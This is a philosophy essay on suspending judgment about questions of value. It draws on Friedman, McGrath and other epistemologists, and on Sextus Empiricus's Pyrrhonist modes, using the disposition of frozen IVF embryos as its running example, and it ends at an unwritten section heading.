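# Suspending judgment about values: when to withhold, how to act meanwhile, and whether it leads to agreement

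## What suspending judgment is, and why questions of value strain it

To suspend judgment is to put off deciding a question one has considered, usually until some condition is met. The ancient Greek sceptics made it a way of life. Philosophers now study it mainly within epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, where the usual examples are questions of fact, such as whether it will rain or who committed a crime. But people also suspend judgment about what is right, what is worth wanting and what they owe to others. They often cannot leave these questions open, because something will happen whether or not anyone has answered them.

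Frozen embryos are a case of this kind. Couples who go through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have embryos left over, which clinics store. Suppose a couple now has the child they wanted and cannot tell whether destroying their remaining embryos is wrong. Emma Haslett (2026), in *It's Time to Decide What to do With My Unused IVF Embryos*, describes the choice as "donate or allow to perish". *The decision-making process for the fate of frozen embryos* reports that most institutions in Japan set a storage period, after which patients must pay for more time, discard the embryos or donate them to research. The national society of obstetrics and gynaecology prohibits giving them to other couples. When the embryos are frozen, patients must also consent to disposal if the clinic cannot contact them after the storage period ends, so a couple who never answers has already agreed to disposal.

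The couple can err by deciding too soon or by never deciding. Premature closure is settling a question before hearing considerations that would have changed the answer, and a couple who discards the embryos in the week the storage bill arrives runs that risk. Eight of the Japanese patients interviewed for *Perceptions and moral distress in surplus embryo disposition among Japanese IVF patients* had chosen to discard, and seven of them described the decision as distressing. Storage costs had led some to discard, and some wondered whether it was acceptable to discard life for the sake of money. Distress does not prove that a decision was mistaken, since people grieve over right decisions too, but the arrival of a bill is a poor reason to think one has considered the question enough. Endless deferral is continuing to withhold judgment when further reflection is no longer worth the time and effort.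 Couples interviewed for *The fate of surplus embryos* tended to prefer postponement, which, according to earlier research cited there, often leaves embryos in clinics indefinitely.

On one view, the couple gets the question right if their answer fits their idealized values, meaning what they would value after reflecting under good conditions, with accurate information, enough time and no bill to pay. But such reflection may not lead to a single answer. In a survey of couples in China, *Patients' Attitudes towards the Surplus Frozen Embryos in China*, more than four-fifths of those with children aged up to three wanted to keep their embryos, while 70% of those with older children chose to end storage. The wish for more children weighed most in these decisions, so the gap may reflect family plans and not opinions about embryos. If even part of it reflects opinions, though, what a couple concludes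 depends on when they reflect. This is path dependence, in which a result depends on the order or accidents of the process that led to it. A better outcome would be value convergence, in which different people, or the same person reflecting on several occasions, arrive at the same or nearly the same values. Whether suspending judgment helps with any of this depends first on what a person who suspends judgment is doing.

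### Why lacking a belief is not enough

The simplest proposal is that a person suspends judgment on a claim when she neither believes nor disbelieves it. Jane Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, rejects this because "even rocks and numbers have that property", a remark she takes from Ralph Wedgwood. People who have never considered the question have it too. Verena Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, gives the example of Satsuki, who has never thought about how many moons Saturn has. Satsuki is not undecided now, though she would be if she considered the matter.

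An older definition therefore required that the person has considered the claim and neither believes nor disbelieves it. Friedman objects that the considering might be brief, incomplete and only accidentally connected with the lack of belief. For example, someone might begin to think about a question for the first time and then faint. When she wakes, she has considered the question and has no belief about it, but few would say that she has suspended judgment. Cases like this have persuaded many epistemologists that suspension is an attitude in its own right, alongside belief and disbelief. Scott Sturgeon calls this attitude "committed neutrality".

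Benoit Guilielmo, in *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, instead thinks the older definition needs only one repair: examining the claim must directly cause the absence of belief. On his view, suspension is an incapacity to judge. A pedestrian who sees a car coming and cannot tell whether it will stop has suspended judgment, yet she does not seem committed to neutrality. *Suspension and Scepticism* (2026) also challenges the view that suspending requires a distinctive mental state. Guilielmo's account handles the pedestrian well, but it fits the embryo case badly. People advise one another to suspend judgment about serious questions, and jurors do so on instruction. If suspension is an incapacity, the advice can only be to look for whatever will cause it. The Pyrrhonists, ancient sceptics who described themselves as permanent inquirers, gave something like that advice, but judges ask something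 different of juries.

### Friedman's account: to suspend is to ask

Treating suspension as an attitude raises the question in Friedman's title. If my evidence is too weak for belief, I should not believe, but why should I also suspend judgment? Friedman answers that people suspend judgment in order to inquire. Her full claim is that a person is suspended on a question if and only if they are inquiring into it.

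The first concerns what suspension is about. We say that Alice is suspending judgment about whether it will rain, never that she is suspending judgment that it will rain. The grammar suggests that we suspend judgment on questions, whereas we believe propositions. Friedman's later paper, *Suspension of Judgment Is a Question-Directed Attitude* (2024), adds an argument that does not rest on grammar. Anyone who understands the question of what the earth's core is made of can suspend judgment on it. But the possible answers are countless, and a person without the concept of sulfur cannot even consider an answer that involves it. So suspending judgment on the question cannot consist in having some attitude to each of its answers. The point applies rather well to questions of value. A couple can hold open the question of what they owe their embryos without having considered every answer that a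 philosopher or a priest might give, and they may finally reach an answer that they cannot yet put into words.

Friedman uses "inquiry" to mean a state of mind rather than a set of activities. A detective and a rubbish collector may pick up the same objects at a crime scene, but only the detective is inquiring, because only she aims to find out who did it. Someone inquiring into a question has it on their research agenda, which means that they aim to resolve it and are at least minimally sensitive to information that bears on it, even if they are not actively looking for evidence.

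Friedman argues that inquiring into a question requires suspending judgment about it. She starts from the observation that "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won" sounds terrible. Knowing and wondering can still occur together, as when someone who knows that her keys are in her tennis bag forgets this for twenty minutes and wonders where they are. Friedman concludes that the conflict is one of norms, meaning that a person who knows the answer to a question ought not to be curious about it, wonder about it or inquire into it. She proposes that this is because all these attitudes involve suspending judgment, and someone who suspends judgment while knowing the answer has conflicting attitudes toward the question.

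Friedman is more tentative about the converse, that suspension requires inquiry, but offers several considerations for it. One involves a question with a false presupposition, such as "What colour was Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari?" Someone who learns that Jefferson had no Ferrari should stop both inquiring and suspending judgment, as we would expect if suspending were a way of inquiring. Another is the ordinary meaning of "suspend". Officials suspend a match because of rain only when they mean to resume it, and otherwise they cancel it.

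The obvious difficulty is the stalled inquiry. Suppose a detective has followed every lead she can think of and believes she will never learn how the thief left the building. It seems that she should stop inquiring and suspend judgment. Friedman replies that the detective may give up every investigative activity and still properly remain curious. Someone can know that no evidence will ever turn up about how often Henry VIII ate custard in 1512 and still wonder about it without being at fault.

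### Objections to the account

Michal Masny (2020), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, attacks both halves of the biconditional. He argues that many attitudes clash with knowledge without containing a further attitude that explains the clash. Intending to run a marathon in under an hour is inappropriate for anyone who knows the world record, and we can explain why without supposing that the intention includes suspended judgment. Even if the clash did require a hidden attitude, curiosity or wondering would explain it equally well. Masny also argues that Friedman's reasoning, applied consistently, implies that anyone who has one of these questioning attitudes has them all. His counterexample is a mildly depressed police detective with thirty years' service who investigates a bicycle theft conscientiously because it is his job. The detective aims to find the thief and responds to evidence,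 so he is inquiring by Friedman's own criteria, but he is not at all curious.

The other objection bears more directly on values. Friedman holds that to suspend judgment is in some sense to aim at judging. But it is generally inappropriate to aim at what one believes to be impossible, so on this view a detective who thinks her case insoluble should not continue to suspend judgment. Nor should a couple convinced that nobody will ever know whether an embryo has a claim to life. Friedman's later paper suggests a reply by modeling suspension on curiosity, which can last a lifetime without prompting any action. But the closer suspension comes to idle curiosity, the less it has to do with any intention to answer the question. Masny keeps that intention. On his tentative account, a person suspends judgment about a claim when she neither believes nor disbelieves it, believes that this is her situation,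 and intends to judge one way or the other.

Wagner thinks the disputants are describing different things. She starts from mere indecision, the condition of someone who has taken up a question and not settled it. On her account, suspending judgment is an act of committing oneself to that indecision, and people do it in more than one way. Agnes, a physicist in her seventies, has spent decades studying what, if anything, came before the Big Bang, and has concluded that science will never establish it. She suspends agnostically, treating her indecision as the result of her inquiry and closing the question. Jane, a juror, has heard one of four witnesses and already leans toward guilt. She suspends as a precaution, committing herself to remain undecided until all four have testified, to keep the question open. Wagner also describes a lay judge who believes what he heard on an illegally obtained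 tape but sets the belief aside when reaching a verdict. He suspends only hypothetically, by reasoning as if he were undecided.

If Agnes is suspending judgment, then suspension does not require inquiry. Friedman's reply to such cases is that a person with even a faint interest in the answer is still suspending in Friedman's sense, while a person with no interest has returned to the "null state", where she neither believes any answer nor has any attitude to the question. If she wants to keep track of what she does not know, she can simply believe that she does not know it. This is a coherent description of Agnes, but it does not distinguish her from someone who has forgotten the whole matter, unless the difference is her belief that the question is unanswerable, as it may be.

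Leonardo Flamini's *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance* (2024) goes further and separates suspension from belief altogether. Flamini borrows the philosopher Jonathan Cohen's notion of acceptance, which means deliberately using a claim as a premise in some context, whatever one believes about it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent in order to plan his defence, while having no opinion on whether he is. To suspend acceptance is to use neither an answer nor its denial as a premise. In Flamini's example, a detective loathes a politician and believes him guilty of murder, but she investigates without presupposing his guilt or innocence and discovers that his wife did it. One can also suspend acceptance when the question is not open for oneself. Someone sure that the earth is round may leave its shape out of account while talking to a friend who thinks it flat,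 to avoid a quarrel. This kind of suspension is useful for questions of value, where convictions are hard to dislodge. A husband who believes that embryos are persons can refrain from relying on that belief while he and his wife discuss the matter, without becoming neutral or pretending to be.

### McGrath's three kinds of neutrality

Matthew McGrath's *Being Neutral* offers the most useful division for practical questions. Like Friedman, he starts from the ordinary use of the word "suspend", but he reaches a different conclusion. Suspending a meeting that has not started means putting it off, and suspending judgment means putting off judgment. More exactly, a person suspends judgment when she refrains from forming a belief on a question because she aims to form one later, or when and only when certain conditions hold that she thinks do not hold yet. Similarly, a child who saves her cake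 refrains from eating it now so that she can eat it later. We can call what would have to happen for the person to make the suspended judgment an exit condition.

The inquiring attitude is the aim of knowing the answer. Agnosticism is a settled neutral attitude that a person holds because her present evidence does not decide the question, and it involves no aim. McGrath identifies it with a middling degree of confidence, too low for belief and too high for disbelief. (Philosophers often measure confidence as a credence, a number from 0 to 1, though McGrath does not insist on numbers.)

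McGrath separates suspension, agnosticism and inquiry by asking what counts as a reason for each. In one case, you have some spots on your skin. Earlier ones were harmless, so you have good reason to think that these are too, and a conclusive test result will arrive in a few days. The coming result is a reason to put off judgment, but not to lower your confidence to the middle of the scale. In another case, you hold the only document that bears on whether a political leader ordered a prisoner's torture. It makes the accusation about 50% likely, and an official is about to destroy it. You have every reason to be agnostic but no reason to wait, since you will never be better placed to judge. Inquiry and suspension can also occur without each other. A baseball umpire who is trying to call a pitch is inquiring into whether it was a strike, but he is not putting off the judgment. And a person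 may drop a hopeless question from her research agenda while remaining ready to judge it if better evidence appears.

The distinction between agnosticism and putting off judgment also helps with a problem about justification. Julia Staffel's *Suspension in Inquiry* explains that, on traditional views, the attitude a person is justified in holding now depends on her current evidence and not on what she might learn later. Yet the prospect of better evidence clearly seems to be a reason to suspend judgment. McGrath's solution is that the traditional view is true of agnosticism, whose justification depends on present evidence alone, whereas putting off judgment is an action, and the reasons for it may concern the future.

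Friedman disputes one of McGrath's cases. Suppose that you must judge whether someone should lose a job, that better evidence will arrive next week, and that you know you are prone to jump to conclusions. McGrath thinks that if you could make yourself entirely incurious until then, you would still be suspending judgment. Friedman answers that you would be back in the null state, with no attitude to the question, and that this is just what you should wish for. They disagree partly about what "suspending judgment" means. Friedman's earlier paper allowed that suspension might take many forms and that the one it described was an active form. But McGrath's sense is more useful to someone with a decision to make, because it includes the plan to come back to the question.

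Suppose three women have each paid for another year of embryo storage. The first has agreed with her husband to decide once they have seen a counsellor and talked to a couple who donated their embryos, and by their son's third birthday at the latest. The second reads and argues about the moral status of embryos most evenings, and means to find out the truth. The third has thought it over, has a credence of about 0.5 that discarding embryos is wrong, and expects to learn nothing more. Only the first is suspending judgment in McGrath's sense, and only she has an exit condition. The second would end her inquiry if she found the truth, but she has made no provision for not finding it. The third is not waiting for anything, so she could discard the embryos tomorrow or keep paying for storage for the rest of her life without inconsistency.

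A suspension of judgment can have an exit condition and still be a bad one. McGrath notes that someone might put off judgment until a cult leader gives permission, and that a politician may suspend judgment on climate change, perhaps unconsciously, to escape pressure to act against donors' wishes. A couple who suspend judgment until they feel certain also have a condition, but they may put off judgment forever. A date is a safer condition, and Wagner counts the day by which a person must act among the possible conditions for precautionary suspension. Wagner adds that very strong evidence should release the person from the commitment before the condition is met.

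It also follows that a person can suspend judgment without finding the arguments evenly balanced. Someone who is fairly confident that embryos have no claim on her can still have good reason to wait if she is likely to learn something from a conversation next month and the embryos will remain viable until then.

### What is different about values

In the skin test case, there is a fact to find, and everyone knows what will reveal it. In the embryo case, there may be no such fact and no known way to find one. On Friedman's terms, a question is sound only if it has a true answer. If there is no truth about whether destroying an embryo is wrong, or about what this couple would value after ideal reflection, then their question is unsound, like the one about Jefferson's Ferrari, and they should drop it once they realise this.

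Even if their question has no answer, the couple is unlikely to realise it. Whether people discover values or make them is itself in dispute, and a couple who is unsure whether there is an answer has some reason to keep looking. If they became convinced there was none, they would still have to do something with the embryos, and they could still do it hastily or with care. The idea of suspension as putting off judgment adapts to this case better than the idea of suspension as inquiry, because people postpone decisions as readily as they postpone judgments. McGrath's definition covers only judgments that form beliefs, so this is an extension of it. The couple could no longer wait until they had found the answer. They would have to end the delay when the process met some condition, such as that each had heard the other out or that neither was exhausted or in mourning.

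It can also be hard to tell whether waiting will make someone a better judge. In one of McGrath's examples, adapted from Joseph Raz, a tired person has to choose between two insurance plans at midnight. She waits because she knows she will reason better in the morning. It is less clear whether a mother will be a better judge of what to do with her embryos when her child is four than she was when the child was one. She will have slept more and will know more about raising children, but she may also just have changed. If the Chinese survey did pick up a shift in how parents regard embryos, we could not tell from its figures whether the parents of older children see the matter more clearly or only differently. To decide that, we would need a view of which conditions are good for reflection, which is also partly a question of value.

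Waiting can also do more harm when the question is one of value. An astronomer can stay undecided about what preceded the Big Bang without doing any harm, but the embryos stay frozen only as long as someone pays. Staying undecided may also be a wrong in itself. Chris Ranalli argues in *Suspensive Wronging* that we can wrong people by being undecided on certain questions that bear on them. If so, a husband who will not make up his mind could wrong the wife who is waiting to know whether they will have another child, whatever happens at the clinic.

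Guilielmo uses Pascal's wager to argue for a stronger conclusion, that the agnostic is in essentially the same position as any other unbeliever and has no separate neutral stance. Pascal asks his reader to bet on whether God exists, and there is no third option, because declining to bet on God amounts to not acquiring the belief. Guilielmo's conclusion seems to go too far, since the agnostic and the atheist make the same bet but differ in confidence and would respond differently to new evidence. The wager does show that someone can have a neutral attitude without having a neutral act available. A couple can be agnostic about embryos, put off judging, or even keep every view of the matter out of their premises in Flamini's way, but at the end of the storage period the clinic will either keep the embryos or dispose of them.

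## The Pyrrhonist method: opposing arguments until neither side prevails

The Pyrrhonists treated suspending judgment as a skill. They took their name from Pyrrho of Elis, a younger contemporary of Aristotle who wrote nothing. The fullest account of their practice is *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, a physician who probably lived in the second or third century CE. Sextus sorts philosophers by how their inquiries have turned out. Dogmatists, among whom he counts Aristotle, Epicurus and the Stoics, think they have found the truth. Some later members of Plato's Academy held that nobody can find it. The sceptics are still looking. The Greek word *skeptikos* means something like "investigator", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014).

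Sextus defines a sceptic by an ability rather than a set of beliefs. A sceptic can set any appearance or argument against a conflicting one so that the two seem equally convincing, a balance that translators call equipollence. Suspension of judgment follows, and then tranquillity. Massie (2013), in *Philosophy and Ataraxia in Sextus Empiricus*, reads this sequence as an exercise that Sextus invites readers to try, to see whether they get the same results. Sextus's examples from ethics make the exercise fairly easy to try.

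### Tattooing an infant, step by step

The exercise starts with a conflict that bothers someone. In a passage reprinted in Fordham University's *Sextus Empiricus*, Sextus observes that his own people think tattooing shameful, while many Egyptians and Sarmatians tattoo their babies. He lists dozens of such conflicts, some between nations and some between philosophers. At the court of Dionysius, the tyrant of Sicily, Plato and Aristippus were each offered a flowered robe of a kind that Persians respected. Plato sent his back because he considered it women's clothing, but Aristippus accepted his.

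Most people would shrug at this disagreement over tattooing babies, but the future sceptic is troubled because she cannot tell which side to agree with. She hopes to find peace by discovering the truth, so she collects arguments. Sextus gives none about tattoos beyond the customs themselves, but we can supply some. Tattooing hurts, the mark is permanent, and the baby cannot refuse it. On the other side, the mark gives the child a place among her people, and parents make many permanent choices for their infants. The sceptic needs arguments on both sides. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who only finds a flaw in the case against tattooing may be left without a belief, but she has not suspended judgment in Sextus's sense because she has not yet considered the case for it.

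She then finds that the two sets of arguments convince her equally. According to Sextus, she reports only how the arguments strike her at the moment and does not claim that they really are equal. Her mind comes to a standstill, and she neither affirms nor denies that tattooing babies is shameful. Scholars disagree about whether she suspends judgment to obey a rule of rationality or simply because the opposing arguments have that effect on her. Machuca, in *Does Pyrrhonism Have Practical or Epistemic Value?*, favours the second view.

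Tranquillity is the last stage of the method, and it comes unexpectedly. Sextus compares the sceptics to the painter Apelles, who tried to paint the foam on a horse's mouth, gave up, and threw his sponge at the picture. The sponge left a mark that looked just like foam. The sceptics likewise hoped to reach tranquillity by settling their questions, failed to settle them, and found that tranquillity followed anyway.

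Sextus does offer an explanation, specifically about values. A person who believes that something is good by nature is tormented while she lacks it, and overexcited and afraid of losing it once she has it. A person who has no view about what is good or bad by nature does not pursue or avoid anything intensely. She still feels cold and thirst, but is spared the further belief that they are evils. This account is plausible for greed or the fear of death, but less so for the tattooed baby, since a Greek who thinks the practice shameful may not be troubled by what Sarmatians do.

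### Is anything good or bad by nature?

Sextus also takes these conflicts to count against any claim that a thing is good "by nature". Against people who say this of the virtuous life, he points to sages who choose a life that includes pleasure. The argument depends on the premise that whatever is good by nature would appear good to everyone. Since people disagree about virtue, pleasure and everything else, nothing is good by nature, and the same reasoning applies to what is bad.

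A believer in natural goodness can reply that some people fail to see it. Sextus himself says that honey tastes bitter to people with jaundice, and we do not usually conclude from this that honey is neither sweet nor bitter. Sextus would ask how the believer knows that she is one of those who see correctly. We can diagnose jaundice by examining the patient, but we have no comparable test for whether the Greeks or the Sarmatians are mistaken about what is good.

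A consistent Pyrrhonist cannot accept the conclusion of this argument either, because someone convinced that nothing is good by nature has answered the question and has no reason to suspend judgment on it. Sextus comes close to accepting the conclusion in *Against the Ethicists*, where he writes that peace comes from thinking that nothing is good or bad by nature. In the *Outlines*, however, he says that we should suspend judgment on the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconciles the two by supposing that the sceptic uses the argument to counterbalance the Dogmatists' arguments without endorsing it.

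### How the Ten Modes generate oppositions

The Pyrrhonists had several sets of techniques for opposing arguments, which they called modes. The oldest set is the Ten Modes, which Sextus elsewhere attributes to Aenesidemus, a philosopher of the first century BCE. Each mode follows the same pattern: a thing appears one way in one situation and an incompatible way in another. Perfume is pleasant to people and unbearable to dung beetles. A tower looks round from a distance and square from nearby. Other modes draw on differences between people, between the sense organs, and between circumstances such as sickness and health. Still others concern what a thing is mixed with, how much of it there is, what it is relative to, and how often we meet it.

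The tenth mode is mainly about ethics, as Sextus says in a passage translated in *Sextus Empiricus puts ethnographic material to philosophical purposes* (2022). The mode draws on ways of life, customs, laws, myths and philosophical doctrines. A sceptic can oppose any of these to any other. For instance, Greek law forbids adultery, but the Massagetae, a people of Central Asia, are indifferent to it, and the poets describe gods who commit it.

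Several of the other modes also apply to values. One opposes judgments made in different circumstances. For example, an embryo may seem precious to a woman whose fertility treatment has just failed and an administrative matter to one who has three children. Another concerns frequency, since a practice may horrify people who see it once but not trouble those who see it daily.

Scholars disagree about how two conflicting appearances lead to suspension. Julia Annas and Jonathan Barnes add the premise that we have no reason to prefer one situation to the other, and derive suspension as a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a sceptic could not assert this premise, because it is a theoretical claim. Benjamin Morison proposes that each mode instead produces a pair of matching arguments. For example, one argument is that tattooing babies seems shameful to Greeks, so it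 is shameful, and the other is that it seems fine to Sarmatians, so it is fine. Anyone who relies on the first argument will find it hard to reject the second, because it reasons in the same way.

On Morison's reading, the Ten Modes work well against people who argue from how things seem to them, as most of us do about values. They are much less effective against someone who has other reasons. For example, a Greek might object to tattooing a baby because the needle can cause an infection. His reason doesn't depend on Greek custom, so the sceptic needs other methods to answer him.

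### Agrippa's Five Modes on a single moral claim

A later set, the Five Modes, is attributed to Agrippa, about whom historians know almost nothing. The modes are disagreement, regress, relativity, hypothesis and circularity. Suppose a Greek father claims that tattooing an infant is wrong.

The sceptic begins with disagreement. Sarmatian parents deny that tattooing is wrong, so the father cannot settle the question by appealing to what people think. If he answers that the wrongness is plain to him, the sceptic turns to relativity. Tattooing seems wrong to someone brought up in Greece, but this does not show whether it is wrong in itself.

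The father now gives as his reason that the child cannot consent to a permanent mark. Asked why that matters, he says that people have the right to decide what happens to their own bodies. Asked why they have this right, he must find another reason, and then a reason for that one. If he never stops, he has no starting point for establishing anything, which is the mode of regress.

He may decide to stop and assume that everyone has authority over their own body. The sceptic may then use the mode of hypothesis and assume that parents have authority over the bodies of their infants. Sextus argues that if we should believe one person's assumption, we should equally believe another's assumption of the opposite. He adds that if assuming something were a good way to prove it, the father could have assumed from the start that tattooing is wrong, without arguing for it.

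The father can also support his principle about bodies by pointing out that it explains why some acts are wrong, such as marking a child who cannot refuse. But he set out to prove that marking the child is wrong, so this argument is circular.

A chain of reasons must go on forever, stop somewhere or return to where it began, so the modes of regress, hypothesis and circularity cover every case. Wong (2017), in *Unmitigated Skepticism*, argues that the modes are instructions for conducting a conversation, and that the many readers who take them to show that nobody can justify anything misread them. If the other person stops at an unsupported claim, for example, the sceptic makes an incompatible unsupported claim, which requires no theory of justification. Wong's reading also avoids a problem for Barnes, who thinks that Sextus condemns all three forms of argument as bad. A bad argument for a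 claim gives us no reason to suspend judgment on it. If someone predicts on the authority of Nostradamus that the world will end tomorrow, we do not become undecided about whether it will.

Even when the modes are read as instructions, not every exchange ends in a tie. The sceptic could also have answered the father by assuming that the pain of infants does not matter. That assumption is as unsupported as the father's, but almost nobody finds it as convincing. Sextus defines equipollence as equal credibility, so an opposing assumption has to be as believable as the one it opposes. The Five Modes explain why further argument may fail to decide between two moral starting points that people find equally believable. If people find one more believable, the modes show only that it has no proof.

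One can also deny that the father's circle was a bad one. The political philosopher John Rawls thought that we justify moral views by adjusting our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together. Martha Nussbaum holds that Sextus never showed this kind of justification to be impossible. Machuca replies that she underestimates the challenge that disagreement poses. He has a point, since a Sarmatian could adjust his own principles and judgments until they fitted just as well. But requiring coherence would at least rule out the many sets of moral opinions that do not fit together.

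### Does the skill track the evidence?

If someone can find an equal argument against any claim, the evidence may be evenly balanced, or she may just be good at arguing. Several passages in Sextus support the second explanation. He says that sceptics study natural science in order to oppose an equal argument to every argument, and for the sake of tranquillity, and that they approach ethics in the same way. Some sceptics treated the slogan "to every argument an equal argument is opposed" as an instruction to oppose one, so that no Dogmatist could persuade them to give up the search and miss tranquillity. At the end of the *Outlines*, Sextus says that sceptics sometimes use weak arguments on purpose, because they regard Dogmatists as patients and a weak argument may be enough to treat a mild case.

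Sextus also has a reply for a sceptic who meets a theory she cannot refute. Before the founder of a school was born, he says, the school's theory was already sound, though nobody had seen it. In the same way, a sound argument against the theory may exist now without anyone having found it, so we should not yet assent. This reasoning has some merit when applied to values, because people have abandoned moral views that once seemed unanswerable. But it applies equally to every theory, including the true one if there is one, so we cannot use it to decide which theories to doubt.

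Machuca (2021), in *Can the Skeptic Search for Truth?*, gives the best defence of Sextus against the charge that sceptics maintain balance artificially. If they did, they would have to ignore any argument that seemed stronger than its rivals. They would then be deceiving themselves, and Sextus would be lying when he says, as he often does, that a dispute has remained unresolved up to now. Machuca thinks that equipollence is epistemic as well as psychological, since the sceptic weighs the credentials of each argument to see whether any deserves preference. The sceptic can use her society's standards to do this without endorsing them.

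Machuca shows that a Pyrrhonist can be honest, but an honest person may still have a biased procedure. Someone who always works on whichever side is losing, and stops as soon as the two are balanced, will reach a tie on most questions where arguments are plentiful, as they are in moral philosophy. She need not ignore or invent anything to do so. To find out whether a tie reflects the arguments, she would have to put the same effort into both sides and continue for a while after they were balanced. Machuca's sceptic, who remains open to new arguments after suspending judgment, might do this, but the skill as Sextus defines it does not require it.

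### Inquiring for the sake of peace of mind

The sceptic's motive makes this doubt about the procedure more serious. Sextus says that she is still inquiring, but also that her aim is tranquillity. If she has learned that suspending judgment brings tranquillity, it is not obvious why she should keep looking for the truth. Gisela Striker thinks the sceptic loses interest in philosophical problems at this stage. Richard Bett thinks the sceptic replaces inquiry with expertise in producing opposed arguments.

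The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four further positions. John Palmer holds that Pyrrhonist investigations differ from ordinary ones because the sceptic does not undertake them to discover the truth. Katja Vogt answers that an investigation is genuine if it follows norms that respond to the value of truth, even if truth is not its direct goal. Casey Perin argues that the sceptic wants both truth and tranquillity. Svavarsson's *Investigation and Tranquillity in Sextus Empiricus* (2024) distinguishes the aim built into an activity from a person's reason for taking it up. On this account, the sceptic's methods aim at truth, but she uses them only to preserve her peace of mind.

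Perin's view fits Sextus's opening classification best. If sceptics are *still* investigating what the Dogmatists claim to have found, they are presumably looking for the same thing. Machuca compares them to a doctor who has not found the cause of a disease and says she is continuing to investigate. We would naturally assume that she is still looking for the cause. But Perin has to explain why someone who took up inquiry to gain peace should now want truth for its own sake. Machuca answers that some people are inquisitive by temperament or training.

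Svavarsson's distinction is sound but limited. A doctor may work only for her fee and still make careful diagnoses, but her motive does no harm because she is paid whatever she finds. The experienced Pyrrhonist is more like a doctor who is paid only when the tests are inconclusive. Wanting that result does not prove that she cheated to get it, but we would want someone else to check her work. We would also want someone else to check the reasoning of a couple who feel relieved each time they conclude that the arguments about their embryos are evenly balanced.

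Myles Burnyeat doubts that the relief would come at all. He thinks the sceptic can hardly be tranquil unless she is in some sense satisfied "that no answers are forthcoming". A person who thinks the answer might be found tomorrow still has something to be anxious about. But Sextus cannot allow her to believe that no answer will come, because that is the Academics' position. Machuca even objects to calling the Pyrrhonists perpetual inquirers, because the phrase suggests they know they will fail.

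Hauptli (2005) grants Burnyeat's point but suggests that the sceptic could suspend all her first-level beliefs, about tattoos or honey, and keep second-level beliefs about how the arguments balance. This makes her consistent, but she is no longer suspending judgment about everything she investigates. Michael Frede's work suggests a reply that requires her to give up less. After many failed inquiries, the sceptic might come to feel that answers do not turn up, much as a fisherman might decide that a pond is empty. Her belief would come from experience, not from a theory about the limits of knowledge.

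Massie denies that anything has to guarantee that suspending judgment leads to tranquillity. Sextus says only that tranquillity comes "afterwards", and in his story of Apelles the painter gets his result without aiming at it. Massie thinks that once the sceptic no longer needs inquiry as a means to peace, she can pursue it for its own sake without anxiety. This reading is probably the closest to what Sextus wrote, but it also means that he doesn't promise tranquillity. Machuca adds that whether suspension calms a person depends largely on her temperament. For example, some mathematicians suffer over unsolved paradoxes, while others enjoy them.

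Even where suspending judgment brings calm, calm may be the wrong response. Nussbaum argues that the world is disturbing, and that a person who is disturbed with good reason will not be satisfied if the disturbance disappears only from her own mind. Machuca answers that this assumes some things really are bad, which is what the sceptic questions. That is fair as a point about debate, but someone who is not already a sceptic is entitled to consider Nussbaum's objection, since if some things are bad, being calm about them could be a way of failing to notice that they are bad.

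### How much the Pyrrhonist stops believing

Frede's reply to Burnyeat works only if a Pyrrhonist may have beliefs of some kind, and scholars have argued about this since the late 1970s. Sextus says that sceptics assent to the feelings that appearances force on them but not to any of the "non-evident" things that the sciences investigate. Frede concludes in *The Skeptic's Beliefs* that a sceptic can consistently have all sorts of views. On his interpretation, permitted and forbidden beliefs differ in how a person comes by them, not in their subject. A man brought up by Stoics can believe in the Stoic God because of his upbringing and still be a sceptic, but a philosopher who believes in the same God because of a proof is a Dogmatist.

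Burnyeat and Barnes think that the sceptic gives up all beliefs. Burnyeat holds that when the sceptic says honey seems sweet, she is acknowledging an appearance and taking no view about honey. Barnes compares the remark to "ouch", which expresses pain without stating that one is in pain. Both argue that even an ordinary belief, such as that the bathwater is tepid, presupposes a criterion for telling true appearances from false ones, and that the sceptic has suspended judgment about whether one exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person can have a reliable criterion even while doubting that she has one. A third group, including Perin, lets the sceptic have beliefs, but only about how things appear to her.

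Barnes called sceptics who keep everyday beliefs "urbane" and those who keep none "rustic", a term he borrowed from the ancient physician Galen. According to the encyclopedia, the evidence favours Frede's urbane sceptic, and his interpretation does make better sense of Sextus's remark that sceptics accept, in an everyday way, that piety is good. Wong rejects both labels as too imprecise and defends a sceptic with no commitments.

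On the urbane interpretation, the Greek father may continue to believe that tattooing babies is shameful if he believes it because he was raised to. If he had doubted the custom and come to the same view by argument, he would have to give that view up. People who use the method therefore keep the values they inherited but lose those they worked out for themselves. This is awkward for anyone reflecting on their values, because most people hope for the reverse. They take up reflection partly because they suspect that their upbringing misled them. The rustic sceptic gives up both kinds of value, and so has only impressions of what seems good to reflect with.

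### No rule for finishing

A couple with frozen embryos could still learn a good deal from Sextus. Each could make the best case for the view they do not hold, and avoid treating a flaw in the other's argument as support for their own. They could use the Ten Modes to ask whether they would still hold their opinion in different circumstances, and the Five Modes to find the assumptions they can give no further reasons for. They could do all this without wanting tranquillity or trying to make the two sides equally convincing.

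They would get less help if the exercise left them leaning to one side. Sextus says that anyone who finds one impression more credible than another, on any non-evident matter, takes on the character of a Dogmatist. Suppose that after months of argument the wife thinks discarding the embryos is somewhat more likely than not to be permissible. Sextus would have her look for more arguments on the other side until she no longer leans either way. He does not consider whether a moderate lean might be enough to settle the matter, or how strong it would have to be.

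Sextus also does not say when to stop if the arguments do balance. In McGrath's terms, the Pyrrhonist has no exit condition beyond finding the truth, and she has trained herself to meet every candidate for the truth with an equal argument. Machuca is right that she does not rule out success, but Sextus holds that every matter of inquiry falls under the Five Modes, so it is hard to see what she would count as success. She has no deadline, no measure of how much argument is enough, and no way to tell which questions deserve another year. Sextus could do without such rules because his sceptic, when she has to act, follows appearances and the customs of her country. In Japan the custom is a storage period and a consent form, so a couple who followed it would reflect for as long as the clinic's schedule allowed.

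## Deciding whether a question calls for suspension

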